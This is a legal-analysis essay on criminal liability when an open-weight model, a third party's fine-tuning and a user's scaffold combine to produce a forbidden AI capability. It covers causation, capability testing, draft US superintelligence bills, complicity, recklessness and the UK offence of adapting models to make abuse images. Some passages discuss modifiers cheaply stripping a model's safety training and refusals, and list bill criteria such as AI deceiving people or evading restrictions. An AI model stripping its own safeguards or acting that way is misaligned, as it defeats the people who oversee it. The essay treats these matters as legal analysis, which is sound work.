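The comparison with the two attackers isn't exact, because their victim can die only once, while two systems can each have X. B's version would have had X before C received it, and C then built a second system that also had it. The statute would have to specify which system's capability counts.

In other respects, but-for causation suits a capability better than an injury. Nobody could repeat the night of Banka's death without the heroin, but investigators can run C's system without B's fine-tuning as often as they like. That avoids some of the guesswork that troubled the Court. One expert said Banka's death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin, and the Court asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50%, 15% or 5% more likely. In the scenario, the jury only has to decide whether the system reaches the limit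 without B's work.

B might object that C would have downloaded a similar model from someone else. A court would probably ignore this, just as a murderer can't defend himself by proving that a second gunman was waiting to kill the same victim. To prove causation, the prosecution would have to show that C's actual system needed B's work, not that X would never have existed without B. This makes causation easier to prove, but it could also expose people to liability when their work made no practical difference to what C could build.

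### When someone else makes the final decision

A contribution can be necessary but still too remote for criminal liability. In *Burrage*, the Court agreed to consider whether the jury also had to find that the death was foreseeable, but it decided the case without answering that question.

English law has a firmer rule when the later event is another person's free choice. In the leading case, a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another adult, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug himself, according to The Times' *Regina v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007).

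The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) quotes the reasoning at length. The law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as responsible for their own decisions. Urging someone to act may make the act much more likely, but it doesn't cause the act the way a stove causes a kettle to boil. The exceptions cover the young and the vulnerable, and cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake. The House of Lords also endorsed a broader rule from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under that rule, the first person is normally not responsible if a second makes a free, deliberate and informed decision to exploit the situation, unless the two are acting together.

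This could easily describe C. If C understood what B's version could do and deliberately built a system with X, C's decision would probably break the causal chain from B, and from A, who is one step further back. B might still be an accomplice if it meant to help C, but that is a separate basis for liability.

Benjamin Field's case tested how much the person who acts later has to know. Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old man who had changed his will in Field's favour. Farquhar died after consuming whisky and a prescribed sedative. The judge told the jury that giving Farquhar the whisky could be a cause of death unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him. In 2021, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, reasoning that Field's secret intention had changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing. In 2026, a different panel of the same court disagreed and quashed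 the conviction.

Prosecutors appealed, and one issue in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Field* (2026) was whether to reconsider *Kennedy*. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, the justices unanimously held that *Kennedy* is still good law. A person's decision to drink or take a drug isn't uninformed merely because the supplier secretly wants it to kill him. If courts apply the same principle to AI, C's decision to turn B's model into a system with X wouldn't be uninformed merely because C didn't know that B had published the model hoping somebody would do so.

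It is different if C is ignorant about the model itself. The Court of Appeal said that murder would have been a straightforward charge if prosecutors could prove that Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, intending him to drink and die. Farquhar would then not have known what made drinking so dangerous. The court also discussed a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him. Unlike Farquhar, the swimmer relies on the lie in deciding to take the risk. C might be in a similar position if B hid the purpose of its fine-tuning, or if C relied on A's false assurance that nobody could give the model X.

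C might also be ignorant without having been deceived. Suppose C wanted a bookkeeping agent and produced X by accident. C acted freely but hardly made an informed decision to create X, so C's act might not break the chain of causation. C's ignorance would then strengthen the causal link back to A and B, even if they knew no more than C did. In practice, the mental element would have to prevent unfair convictions.

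*Kennedy* doesn't fit a capability-defined offence perfectly. Its rule partly protects people's freedom to take risks with their own bodies, whereas C's decision mainly endangers others. Another difference is that the heroin was already dangerous when the supplier handed it over, but A's model didn't yet have X. This second difference helps A, because the later actor created the danger rather than just exposing himself to it.

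A legislature could also choose a different rule. Lord Bingham, who gave the *Kennedy* judgment, warned that causation is not "a single, unvarying concept" and depends on context. If a statute made it a crime to release weights that others could readily turn into a system with X, C's modification would be what Parliament wanted to prevent, so a court would have little reason to treat it as breaking the chain of causation.

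### Creating an ability, drawing it out and removing a restriction

The eight tests can show that B's fine-tuning made a difference without showing what it did to the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung observe in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that modifying a model can increase its risks by improving its capabilities or by weakening its safety features. Improving a capability can mean giving the model a new ability or making it reliable at something it could already do occasionally. A prosecutor should distinguish these three changes because they affect who caused X.

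B created the ability if A's model could not do the task in any realistic set-up. This is the simplest case against B, but inability is difficult to prove. If a model fails 1,000 independent attempts at a task, its chance of success on each attempt could still be around 0.3%, and someone who made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The prosecution can therefore establish only that A's model could not do the task within a certain number of attempts. It would help to show that B trained the model on a stronger model's answers and that A's model had never produced anything comparable.

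If A's model already succeeded occasionally and B made it succeed more often, B drew out an existing ability. Both companies contributed, and whether B's part was necessary depends on the statute's threshold. A can argue that an unreliable ability isn't the capability the law forbids, and B can argue that it only improved what A had built. Both arguments have some merit, and which is stronger may depend on whether the user can recognise a successful attempt.

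B removed a restriction if A had trained its model not to use an ability it already had. Suppose two models both score 5 out of 100. One attempts all 100 tasks, while the other refuses 90 and succeeds on 5 of the remaining 10. The first is probably incapable, but the second may be quite capable and trained to refuse. The 10 tasks may also have been unusually easy. If A kept a copy from before safety training, testing it might settle the question.

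A law against creating capability X doesn't clearly cover removing the refusals that block it. In the ordinary sense, a model that refuses to use X still has it, just as a locksmith who refuses to burgle a house still knows how to open the door. On that reading, A might be guilty of training a model with X despite taking precautions, while B, who removed them, would not be guilty because B only made X available. But if the official test counts every refusal as a failure, A's model would lack X and B would have introduced it. The statute should specify how to count refusals. A separate offence of deliberately disabling safeguards would deal with B more directly.

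B may not know which of these things it did. Williams and colleagues point out that modifiers may have too little access to the original model, or information about it, to identify the risks of their changes. Original developers are unlikely to foresee every modification. A's internal tests could therefore be the best evidence of what B changed, although B may never have seen them.

### Why a model has no single score

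In the eight tests, A's weights score 5% alone, 12% with the scaffold, 10% with long inference and 25% with both, while B's version scores between 20% and 70%. The statute's test therefore has to specify the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts.

The number of attempts could decide the case by itself. Suppose A's base model has a 5% chance of success on every task, attempts are independent, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. With 14 attempts, its success rate is 1 − 0.95^14, or just over 51%, so A's model has X with no help from B or C. B's version needs only four attempts to pass:

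1 − 0.80^4 = 59%

The investigators need the result of every attempt, not only the average, to check whether the 5% comes from a few tasks the model always solves.

Testers often get less out of a model than it can do, because they give it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little computing time. Researchers call this under-elicitation, and it happens even in careful tests. The models AISI tested solved more hacking tasks with larger token budgets, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC Prize's games nearly tripled after OpenAI changed the model's memory settings.

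It is harder to prove that a system lacks a capability than that it has one. A system that succeeds on a task under fair conditions can do that task, but a failure shows only that it failed in that set-up. The case against B relies on a failure, because the prosecution has to show that C's system would not have had X without B's fine-tuning. In the scenario, the evidence is that A's original model scored 25% with C's scaffold and inference.

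B's lawyers would attack that figure. C presumably adjusted the scaffold to suit B's version, and A's model may have failed because it expected tool requests in a different format. If a defence expert fixed the format and raised the score from 25% to 52%, B's fine-tuning would no longer be a but-for cause. The expert might not need to reach 50%, because the prosecution has to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. It could be enough to show that the investigators made only a half-hearted attempt to get A's model working and that a competent attempt might well have succeeded.

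Testers might keep improving the full system until it passes, but stop improving the alternatives while they still fail. The prosecution could reduce this risk by having independent teams try to get the best possible result from every combination of contributions, with equal time and money. The teams should also agree on the method before seeing the scores.

The date of the test matters too. A trial might take place two years after A released its model, and the original model might pass with a better scaffold that didn't exist when B started work. That wouldn't prove it could have passed then, so to answer that question investigators should use the methods available at the time. A court would also have to decide whether "available" includes a method that only one laboratory knew about.

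### What the prosecution would need to keep

To separate the contributions, investigators need saved copies of the exact weights that A released, the weights after B's fine-tuning and the version of the scaffold that C ran. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can show that nobody has altered the copies. If B published its fine-tuning as a separate correction file, investigators can remove B's contribution by leaving that file out. If C later trained a new model on its system's output, switching off the scaffold won't separate the contributions, because some of the scaffold's effect is now in the new model's weights.

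Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights at different stages of training. By testing the checkpoints from B's run, the investigators could find roughly when the score rose and what data B was using at the time. A sharp rise after B introduced a particular dataset would be much better evidence than the final score alone. It would also give the prosecution specific dates to check in B's internal messages and test results, though it wouldn't prove what B knew.

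C's logs need to record the instructions, tool calls, token limits, sampling settings and every attempt, including the failures. Just Security notes that a model may respond differently to the same input, so an output can be impossible to reproduce. The guide adds that interacting with other changing systems can make a model's behaviour even less predictable. A scaffold that searches the web may find different pages next year, and a program it relied on may have been updated. Investigators would need copies of the original pages and program, or at least enough repeated runs to show that the changes don't affect the result.

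A prosecutor who charges only B doesn't need all eight tests. To show that B's work was necessary, he needs reliable results for the complete system and for the same system without B's fine-tuning. Investigators might be able to run those two tests even if C has lost some of its records. But if C used B's version through an online service and the provider has since deleted it, they can't run either test, and the prosecution would have to rely on old logs that may not contain a fair comparison.

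## Liability of the original trainer

Suppose investigators can prove that C's system would not have had X without A's base model. To convict A, a prosecutor would still need an offence that covers training a modest model and publishing its weights. The statute might cover this by defining a forbidden model by what other people could turn it into. If it doesn't, the prosecutor could argue that A was an accomplice to somebody else's crime, or that releasing the weights was reckless or negligent.

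### A definition that looks ahead

The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" would let a prosecutor charge A directly, without treating anyone else as the main offender. It appears in both S. 2938 and the early summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, but it has much less effect in S. 2938, which doesn't ban superintelligence and uses the definition mainly to set out what the Department of Energy's testing programme should look for. LegisLetter describes the target as systems that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control.

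Sanders and Casar's summary, dated 3 September 2026, used the same phrase in defining a crime. The phrase applied only to the half of the definition about matching human cognition. The other half covered systems able to disempower humanity, which had to have "sufficient capabilities" already. Companies that broke the law faced a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution. Individuals faced a 20-year prison term, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* compared with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

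The bill's full text was not yet public when the senator announced it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The text has since appeared as S. 5493, which the sponsors introduced on 23 September. Stan's account of the new definition covers systems that beat human performance in most domains and systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, but doesn't mention easy modification. The sponsors may not have dropped that phrase, since a news story can leave out a clause.

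The introduced bill also bans any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines, according to Reason, as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions.

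This wording could be worse for A than the older phrase. A prosecutor would have to show only one precursor in the original model, not what B or C could make of it. Even a fairly weak chatbot can deceive a person if someone instructs it to play a con man. If that counts as a precursor, A committed the crime before B downloaded the model. A court might avoid this result by counting only deception that could lead to superintelligence, but it would then have to decide what leads to superintelligence, and AI researchers disagree about that.

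The bill's sponsors have said that existing models can hack into computers and automate research, so Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories run today. The sponsors might not mind, since they also want to pause advanced development. But the argument matters for a company like A, which is far from the frontier and might assume that a superintelligence ban doesn't apply to it.

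The bill also bans possession. A presumably keeps a copy of its model, so A could commit a new offence years after training by keeping that copy after learning that the model had a precursor. Anyone else who had downloaded the weights could commit the same offence in the same way.

The bill may fail, but later legislation could reuse its wording. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it faced long odds in Congress. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, according to Reason.

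### What "easily" could mean

A statute that used the older phrase would need some way to measure how easy a modification is. B's fine-tuning took 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP. On 32 chips like DeepSeek's, running at 30% of their peak speed, that would take about two and a half days:

2.1 × 10^21 ÷ (32 × 0.3 × 10^15) ≈ 219,000 seconds

| Measure | B's fine-tuning | Problem with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $2,100 of computation | Omits staff, data and failed attempts |
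| Time | About two and a half days on 32 chips | Omits the time B spent finding a method that worked |
| Share of compute | 0.25% of A's total | The same share of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $250,000 |
| Skill | Depends on B's staff | Falls sharply once somebody publishes the method |

B's modification looks easy on the first three measures, but B might have spent two years and several million dollars on failed experiments before this cheap run. If B then published its data and settings, a student could repeat the run over a weekend. Publication would therefore change whether A's model "can easily be modified", even though A had done nothing new.

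As with the tests of causation, a court should use the methods of the time, which here means those that were public when A released the weights. It might also include methods that A knew privately, since a company shouldn't benefit from concealing how dangerous its own model is.

In the eight tests, B's fine-tuning alone takes A's model from 5% to 20%, well short of the imaginary statute's 50%. If "modified" means changing the weights, and the official test gives the model no tools and little time, B's work doesn't give A's model X, so A is not guilty, however cheap the fine-tuning was.

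Now suppose the official test includes C's scaffold and a million tokens of reasoning. A's original model scores 25% and B's version scores 70%. Modifying A's model to exhibit X now costs about $2,100, so A is probably guilty. Only the test has changed, not the word "easily". A drafter who wants the law to cover people like A therefore has to specify a test with a strong scaffold and a large token budget.

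### Would the phrase survive a constitutional challenge?

American courts can strike down a criminal law because it is too vague. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered a California law that let police demand identification from people who loitered or wandered on the streets. Edward Lawson challenged the law after police had stopped or arrested him about 15 times in less than two years. California's courts had interpreted it to require "credible and reliable" identification, but nothing specified what counted, so each officer could decide. The Court held that a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and must not encourage arbitrary enforcement.

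The word "easily" seems open to both complaints. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether a $50,000 modification is easy, and a prosecutor could choose between their answers based on his opinion of the company.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is a closer comparison. A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for certain crimes, including any that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of the crime, rather than look at what the defendant had done. They then had to estimate how risky that version was and decide whether the risk was serious enough. The Supreme Court had tried to interpret the clause in four earlier cases before striking it down.

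If nobody has yet modified A's model, a jury would similarly have to imagine a modifier, assume how much skill and money he has, predict what he could achieve, and decide whether the work counted as easy. The Court in *Johnson* was much more comfortable with laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to real conduct, which the jury can examine once B and C have built their system. The phrase is therefore most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge when a prosecutor uses it before anyone has produced X, even though lawmakers would most like to use it then.

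Defenders of the phrase can point to gun law. Since 1968, the federal definition of a firearm has included a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In 1973, an appeals court found that a machine gun could be "readily restored" when the work would take an eight-hour day in a properly equipped machine shop. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms. Someone who had never seen one of these kits built a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. The case was a civil challenge to a regulation, and the Court wasn't deciding whether "readily" was too vague. Still, these cases suggest that courts can apply such a word when somebody can try the conversion and time it.

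A regulator could do the same with weights. The rule on gun kits lists factors such as time, expertise, equipment and expense, and a rule for AI could attach numbers to them. A model might count as easily modified if an official team could give it X within 30 days, using public methods and at most $100,000 of computation. The result would still depend on the team's skill, but A would know what to check.

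A requirement of knowledge or recklessness also helps a vague law survive a court challenge, because it protects people who honestly didn't realise they were breaking the law. Advance approval would help too, because a company that could ask the regulator first would have less reason to complain about an unclear word. According to Roll Call, S. 5493 would make developers of advanced AI submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. But A's model is too small to count as advanced under the bill, so A might have no regulator to ask.

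"Could lead to" looks harder to defend than "easily". The phrase includes no measure of cost or likelihood, and almost any useful ability could lead to superintelligence if enough people worked on it for long enough. If only the six listed characteristics count, a court might uphold the provision by ignoring the general phrase and applying the list.

### Helping someone else commit the crime

If the definition doesn't cover A, the prosecutor might try complicity. Complicity requires that someone else committed the crime, and if the statute forbids only training, perhaps nobody did. If the statute also forbids running a system with X, C could be the main offender, but not if C produced X by accident and lacked the required mental element.

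The state of mind needed for complicity is a bigger obstacle. *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) concerned a marijuana sale in which the buyer ran off with the drugs, and either Justus Rosemond or another man on the sellers' side fired a gun. The government argued that Rosemond had at least helped to commit the crime of using a gun in a drug deal. The Supreme Court held that aiding a crime requires an act that furthers it and an intention to bring it about. It accepted that someone who actively takes part in a crime has that intention if he knows in advance what it will involve, which in this case meant learning about the gun early enough to walk away.

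Knowledge can therefore be enough for a participant, though the Court left open the case of a gun-shop owner who knows that a customer is a criminal and doesn't care what he does with the gun. A is much further from the crime. It didn't know that C existed when it published the weights. If A later reads about C's plans, it can't usefully withdraw, since C already has the model.

The other two leading cases are civil, but both apply aiding-and-abetting principles from criminal law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The family alleged that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had no real connection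 with the attack.

*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is probably more useful to A, because it involved a physical product. Mexico accused American gun makers of helping dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. It alleged that the makers knew about these sales and refused to impose controls on their distributors. The Court again ruled unanimously for the defendants. Mexico hadn't identified particular criminal sales that the makers had assisted, and a company's indifference to what some of its customers do doesn't mean it wants them to succeed.

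Both lawsuits failed at an early stage, when courts assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. A prosecutor, who must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, would have little chance of convicting a company that only published the same file for everyone.

A would be at greater risk of liability if it encouraged or helped a suspicious customer. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a drug company sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month by mail, far more than his patients could have needed. The Supreme Court upheld its conspiracy conviction, partly because the company had encouraged the large orders and morphine was a restricted drug. A similar case against A might arise if its engineers helped B choose training data after B had explained that it wanted X. A would then be a participant with advance knowledge, much as in *Rosemond*.

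Some American states have a lesser crime of facilitation. In New York, a person commits it if he believes he is probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, provides the means, and in fact helps that person commit a felony. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that he wanted the crime to happen. If New York made it a felony to run a system with X, facilitation would be easier to use against a company that sold direct access to a customer it distrusted. It would still be hard to use against A, because A had no particular person in mind.

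### England's broader offences

English law on accomplices changed in *R v Jogee* (2016), when the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing another person's crime is only evidence of an intention to help with it. A jury may infer the intention but doesn't have to. On that basis A would be fairly safe in England too.

However, the Serious Crime Act 2007 created three separate offences of encouraging or assisting crime. The first requires an intention to encourage or assist. The second requires only that the defendant believes the crime will be committed and that his act will assist it. The third covers someone who believes his act will assist one or more of several crimes but doesn't know which. None of these requires anyone to commit the main crime, so A could in principle be guilty before C built anything.

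In *R v Sadique* (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had supplied chemicals that drug dealers use to bulk out cocaine and other drugs. The chemicals had lawful uses, as general-purpose technology does, but the business had sold them in circumstances that pointed strongly to drug dealing. Nothing about A's public download page points to criminal use in a similar way.

What might A believe about the people who download its model? Suppose 80,000 people each produce a modified version, roughly the number that Llama had attracted. If each had an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of creating X, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

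1 − 0.9999^80,000 ≈ 99.97%

A company that accepted these figures would believe that somebody would create X. If each modifier's chance were 1 in 100,000, the overall probability would fall to about 55%, and A could say it thought only that X might happen, which is not enough. Nobody can measure such small chances in advance, and they aren't independent because modifiers copy each other's methods. A prosecutor would have a stronger case with an internal message in which somebody at A wrote that a user would certainly create X within a month.

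Even then, creating X isn't necessarily a crime, so A would also have to believe that the other person would have the mental element the offence requires, or be reckless about whether they would. The Act also gives A a defence if it proves that its conduct was reasonable in the circumstances it knew about. In assessing this, a court considers the seriousness of the expected crime and A's purpose. A could argue that it published the model for the 80,000 people who might do something useful with it, but this argument gets weaker as X gets more dangerous.

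### Recklessness and negligence

A legislature could avoid these problems by making it a crime to release weights recklessly. Because the release itself would be the offence, the prosecution wouldn't have to prove that A intended to help C or that C's decision didn't break the chain of causation. According to Reason, the criminal penalties in S. 5493 already cover reckless violations.

Under the Model Penal Code, which many states have copied, a defendant who knowingly takes a serious risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable and taking it falls grossly below what a law-abiding person would do. Whether the risk is justified depends on its likelihood, how bad the result could be and the benefits of taking it. A 1% chance of a new biological weapon might justify a prosecution, even though a 1% chance that someone could use a model to write slightly better spam wouldn't.

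Suppose A ran the eight tests that don't involve B before releasing its model, and got the same results. The model scored 5% alone and 25% with a good scaffold and a million tokens. A would know that its model could do part of the task and that it improved with tools and time. A would also know that fine-tuning regularly produces large gains. It could probably foresee that somebody might reach 50%, even if it couldn't predict who would do it or with what data. Negligence law usually requires a defendant to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events.

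A's lawyers would reply that this is hindsight. Many models score 25% on something dangerous, and most never reach 50%. If every partial success made a release reckless, hardly anyone could publish weights. The defence would be much stronger if A had hired a capable team to fine-tune the model for X and the team had failed. OpenAI obtained this kind of evidence when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous.

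Negligence would make conviction easier because A wouldn't need to have noticed the risk. But 20 years in prison seems harsh for failing to foresee what strangers might do with a model. The standards are also barely settled. Courts often judge professionals by what competent colleagues do, and AI developers disagree about what to test, how thoroughly to test it and what result should stop a release. A regulator would need to settle some of those questions before a jury could fairly convict anyone of negligence.

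### Publishing weights and selling a fine-tuning service

If A had kept its weights private and let B fine-tune a copy on A's machines, A would have had far more control. It could have inspected B's training data, tested the finished copy for X and refused to run it. If C's long sessions had looked dangerous, A could have closed the account. A might still have missed something. A customer can disguise the purpose of its data, and A wouldn't necessarily see the scaffold on C's own computers.

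A loses all of these opportunities on the day it releases open weights. It can publish a corrected version or a warning, but it can't make anyone delete the old file. Safety training doesn't help much either, since a modifier can remove it cheaply.

A company that hosts the model may receive reports, logs and test results. If it then continues to serve the customer, it begins to resemble the knowing participant in *Rosemond*. A company that publishes the weights may never hear about B or C, so it is harder to convict as an accomplice. A rule that considered only what the company knew at the time of the crime would therefore reward companies that publish weights for giving up control.

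The obvious correction is to require a justification for the release itself. S. 2938 does something similar. It defines deployment to include the release of an open-source system, so a developer covered by the bill would have to comply with the testing programme before publishing the weights. Liability for an open model has to depend mainly on what the company knew, or should have found out, before the release, while liability for a hosted model could also depend on how the company responded to later warnings.

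### The incentive not to test

Testing for the worst case can create evidence against the company that does it. If A pays experts to fine-tune its model for X and they succeed, the prosecution can use their dated report to prove that A knew what could happen. Without that report, the prosecution would have to argue about what A must have suspected. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise A to stop testing, which would be bad for everyone else.

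Ignorance can help a defendant, as it did in an English manslaughter case. Honey Rose, an optometrist, failed to examine the back of a young boy's eyes properly and missed signs of a dangerous build-up of fluid. He died five months later, and a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter. In 2017, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that the jury had to judge the risk by what a reasonable optometrist would have foreseen with the information Rose actually had, not with what a proper examination would have revealed. A court that applied this approach to AI would have to ignore what the test A chose not to run would have revealed.

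The American doctrine of wilful blindness limits ignorance as a defence, but the limit is fairly weak. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case, the Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An executive who cancels a test because early results look alarming could meet that standard, but a company that never considered whether its model could become dangerous probably wouldn't.

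Testing also has a legal benefit, since a serious test that finds nothing may be A's best defence. The incentive to avoid testing is strongest for companies that already suspect a bad result, and their models most need testing.

A legal duty to test would stop A from protecting itself by remaining ignorant. If it is a crime to release weights without carrying out a specified test, the prosecution only has to show that the test didn't take place. Honest companies would also no longer have reason to fear that testing puts them at a disadvantage to careless competitors.

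S. 2938 goes further by having the government run the tests. Its programme would use attackers with skills comparable to those of "sophisticated malicious actors" and methods at least as strong as those expected in real attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks, so it could hardly claim that it didn't know about them. But the bill doesn't cover models as small as A's, so A would decide for itself whether to test.

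A company could meet the duty with a bad test by hiring an inexperienced team, giving it poor data and a clumsy scaffold, and filing a reassuring report. The law would need to set a minimum budget, require strong tools and let outsiders repeat the work. It would also need to protect companies that respond well to bad results. American evidence rules already prevent plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies don't hesitate to make them. A similar rule could protect A if it found X and kept the weights private, but it shouldn't protect A if it published them anyway, because the test report would then be the most important evidence in the case.

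### The open-weight developers' objection

Developers of open-weight models argue that they make general tools and can't control what people do with them. The same skill in writing code may help a user with homework, medical records or computer crime. Steel mills aren't prosecuted for the knives their customers make. The threat of prison would fall hardest on small companies and universities, which can't afford large legal departments, and might leave advanced AI in the hands of a few firms that keep their weights secret. Outside researchers, including those who study safety, would also lose models they can inspect and alter.

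Much of this is right. A can't monitor 80,000 modified models, and it would be unfair to treat A as the maker of whatever its least responsible user produces. In its Twitter and Smith & Wesson decisions, the Supreme Court was similarly reluctant to hold suppliers liable for everything their customers do.

But A has other forms of control. It decides which model to release, how capable that model is at release and what technical literature goes into its training data. It can offer a hosted version for six months and see what customers attempt before publishing the weights. It can also release a smaller model, or keep back the version that performs best on dangerous tasks. These measures are imperfect. For example, B could add the omitted scientific papers back through fine-tuning, though B would have to find them and pay for the training. Still, A makes all these choices before B and C become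 involved, and it can decide not to publish if no release would be acceptably safe.

The comparison with steel also depends on how much work remains for the customer. A steel bar needs a good deal of cutting and sharpening to become a knife, and the mill contributes nothing specific to the stabbing. If a $2,100 modification and a freely available scaffold would turn A's model into a system with X, A has supplied something closer to the gun kit that a beginner finished in 21 minutes. The steel mill is the better comparison if the modification would take a large expert team and several million dollars.

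A narrow release offence could use that distinction. Suppose the law required A, before publishing its model, to have a competent outside team spend $100,000 trying to give it capability X with the best public scaffolds, and made it a crime to publish if the team succeeded. B's fine-tuning would fit easily within that budget. If the team reached 70%, as C later did, and A released the weights anyway, A would have little defence. If the team made an honest attempt and got only 40%, A would not be guilty, even if C reached 70% a month later with a newly invented scaffold.

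## Liability of the modifier

B has fewer excuses than A because it chose its own training data, knew which model it was starting from and could watch the scores change as it trained. Britain's Parliament had people in B's position in mind when it passed section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The section is the closest enacted law to a capability-defined offence. It deals only with child sexual abuse images, but its wording is a useful model for a law meant to cover modifiers.

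### What section 72 forbids

British law already punished people who made or possessed AI-generated abuse images, and it could punish someone who explained how to make them, but it didn't cover the models used to make them. Jess Phillips, a Home Office minister, told a Commons committee that offenders were using fine-tuned models to make these images and selling the models to each other, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2025).

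A person commits the new offence by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating" abuse images, or for helping to create them. A person also commits it by possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

"Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. B's weights are electronic information, and a fine-tuned copy that a company hosts for its customers is a service. The definition also covers the separate correction file that B could publish without A's model, because the file helps to create an image even though it can't produce one by itself.

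The government changed the wording in March 2026. The earlier version made it a crime to "make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply" an image generator, according to UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025). A lawyer could have argued that B adapted an ordinary model, not an image generator. The final text removes that argument because it covers adapting any "thing" for the forbidden use. This change matters to anyone who starts with somebody else's general-purpose model, although the minister, Lord Hanson, called the changes minor, according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026).

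A person who possesses or supplies a generator has a defence if he proves that he didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who received a generator without asking for it also has a defence if he didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence covers making or adapting. Parliament presumably thought that nobody could adapt a model for such a use without knowing what he was doing.

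The Act also protects police, intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom, when they handle generators for their work. Companies that test models need protection too, because a developer that fine-tuned its own model to look for this danger could commit the offence it was trying to prevent. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss in this way to look for other dangers. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a separate power that lets ministers authorise organisations to possess generators for testing.

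If a company commits the offence, its directors and managers are personally guilty if they consented to it or connived at it. Connivance roughly means knowing about the offence and letting it continue. Some British statutes also punish directors whose neglect allowed an offence, but this one doesn't, so a director who simply failed to supervise B's engineers would not be guilty.

A British citizen or a company formed in the United Kingdom can commit the offence anywhere in the world. If B were a foreign company that trained the model overseas, this rule would probably not cover it, though supplying the model to people in Britain might still be a crime there.

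Parallel sections cover Northern Ireland and Scotland. In late August 2026, the official text still showed all three sections as not in force. Ministers decide when most of the Act takes effect, and nobody can be charged under these sections until they are in force.

### Why the wording reaches B and usually spares A

Section 72 avoids several of the problems raised so far. The prosecution doesn't have to prove a score on a test, so it doesn't matter how many attempts the model gets or which scaffold it uses. B already has the relevant purpose while training the model, so nobody has to decide whether a capability that appears later can make earlier work criminal. The prosecution also doesn't need the eight tests to separate B's contribution from C's. If B adapted the model for the forbidden use, B is guilty even if nobody ever makes an image with it.

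A usually escapes liability because it built its model for general use. Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that the offence covers models "designed specifically" to generate abuse material, and according to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The factsheet isn't law, but English courts can sometimes use a minister's clear statement in Parliament to resolve an ambiguity in a statute.

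Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, shows how far this protects the original trainer. In November 2025, the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron told the Lords that offenders had used it to make abuse images, and that Stanford researchers had found such images in datasets used to train it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The explanatory notes give models trained on abuse material as an example of what the offence covers. But a developer that unknowingly collected such images among a huge number of ordinary ones didn't make its model "for" creating more of them. Someone who trained that model on a folder of abuse images almost certainly made the resulting model for that purpose.

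Some cases between these two are harder. Suppose B removes a model's content filters to sell a generator of legal adult pornography, knowing that some customers will use it to make abuse images. The Act doesn't specify whose purpose counts, or whether the forbidden use has to be the main one. B may be innocent if only its own aim matters, but may be guilty if a court looks at the product's design and how B advertised it. A few harmless uses shouldn't protect B from liability, though. Kidron complained that the government had narrowed her original proposal to files "deliberately and exclusively" created for abuse images, but the word "exclusively" isn't in the Act.

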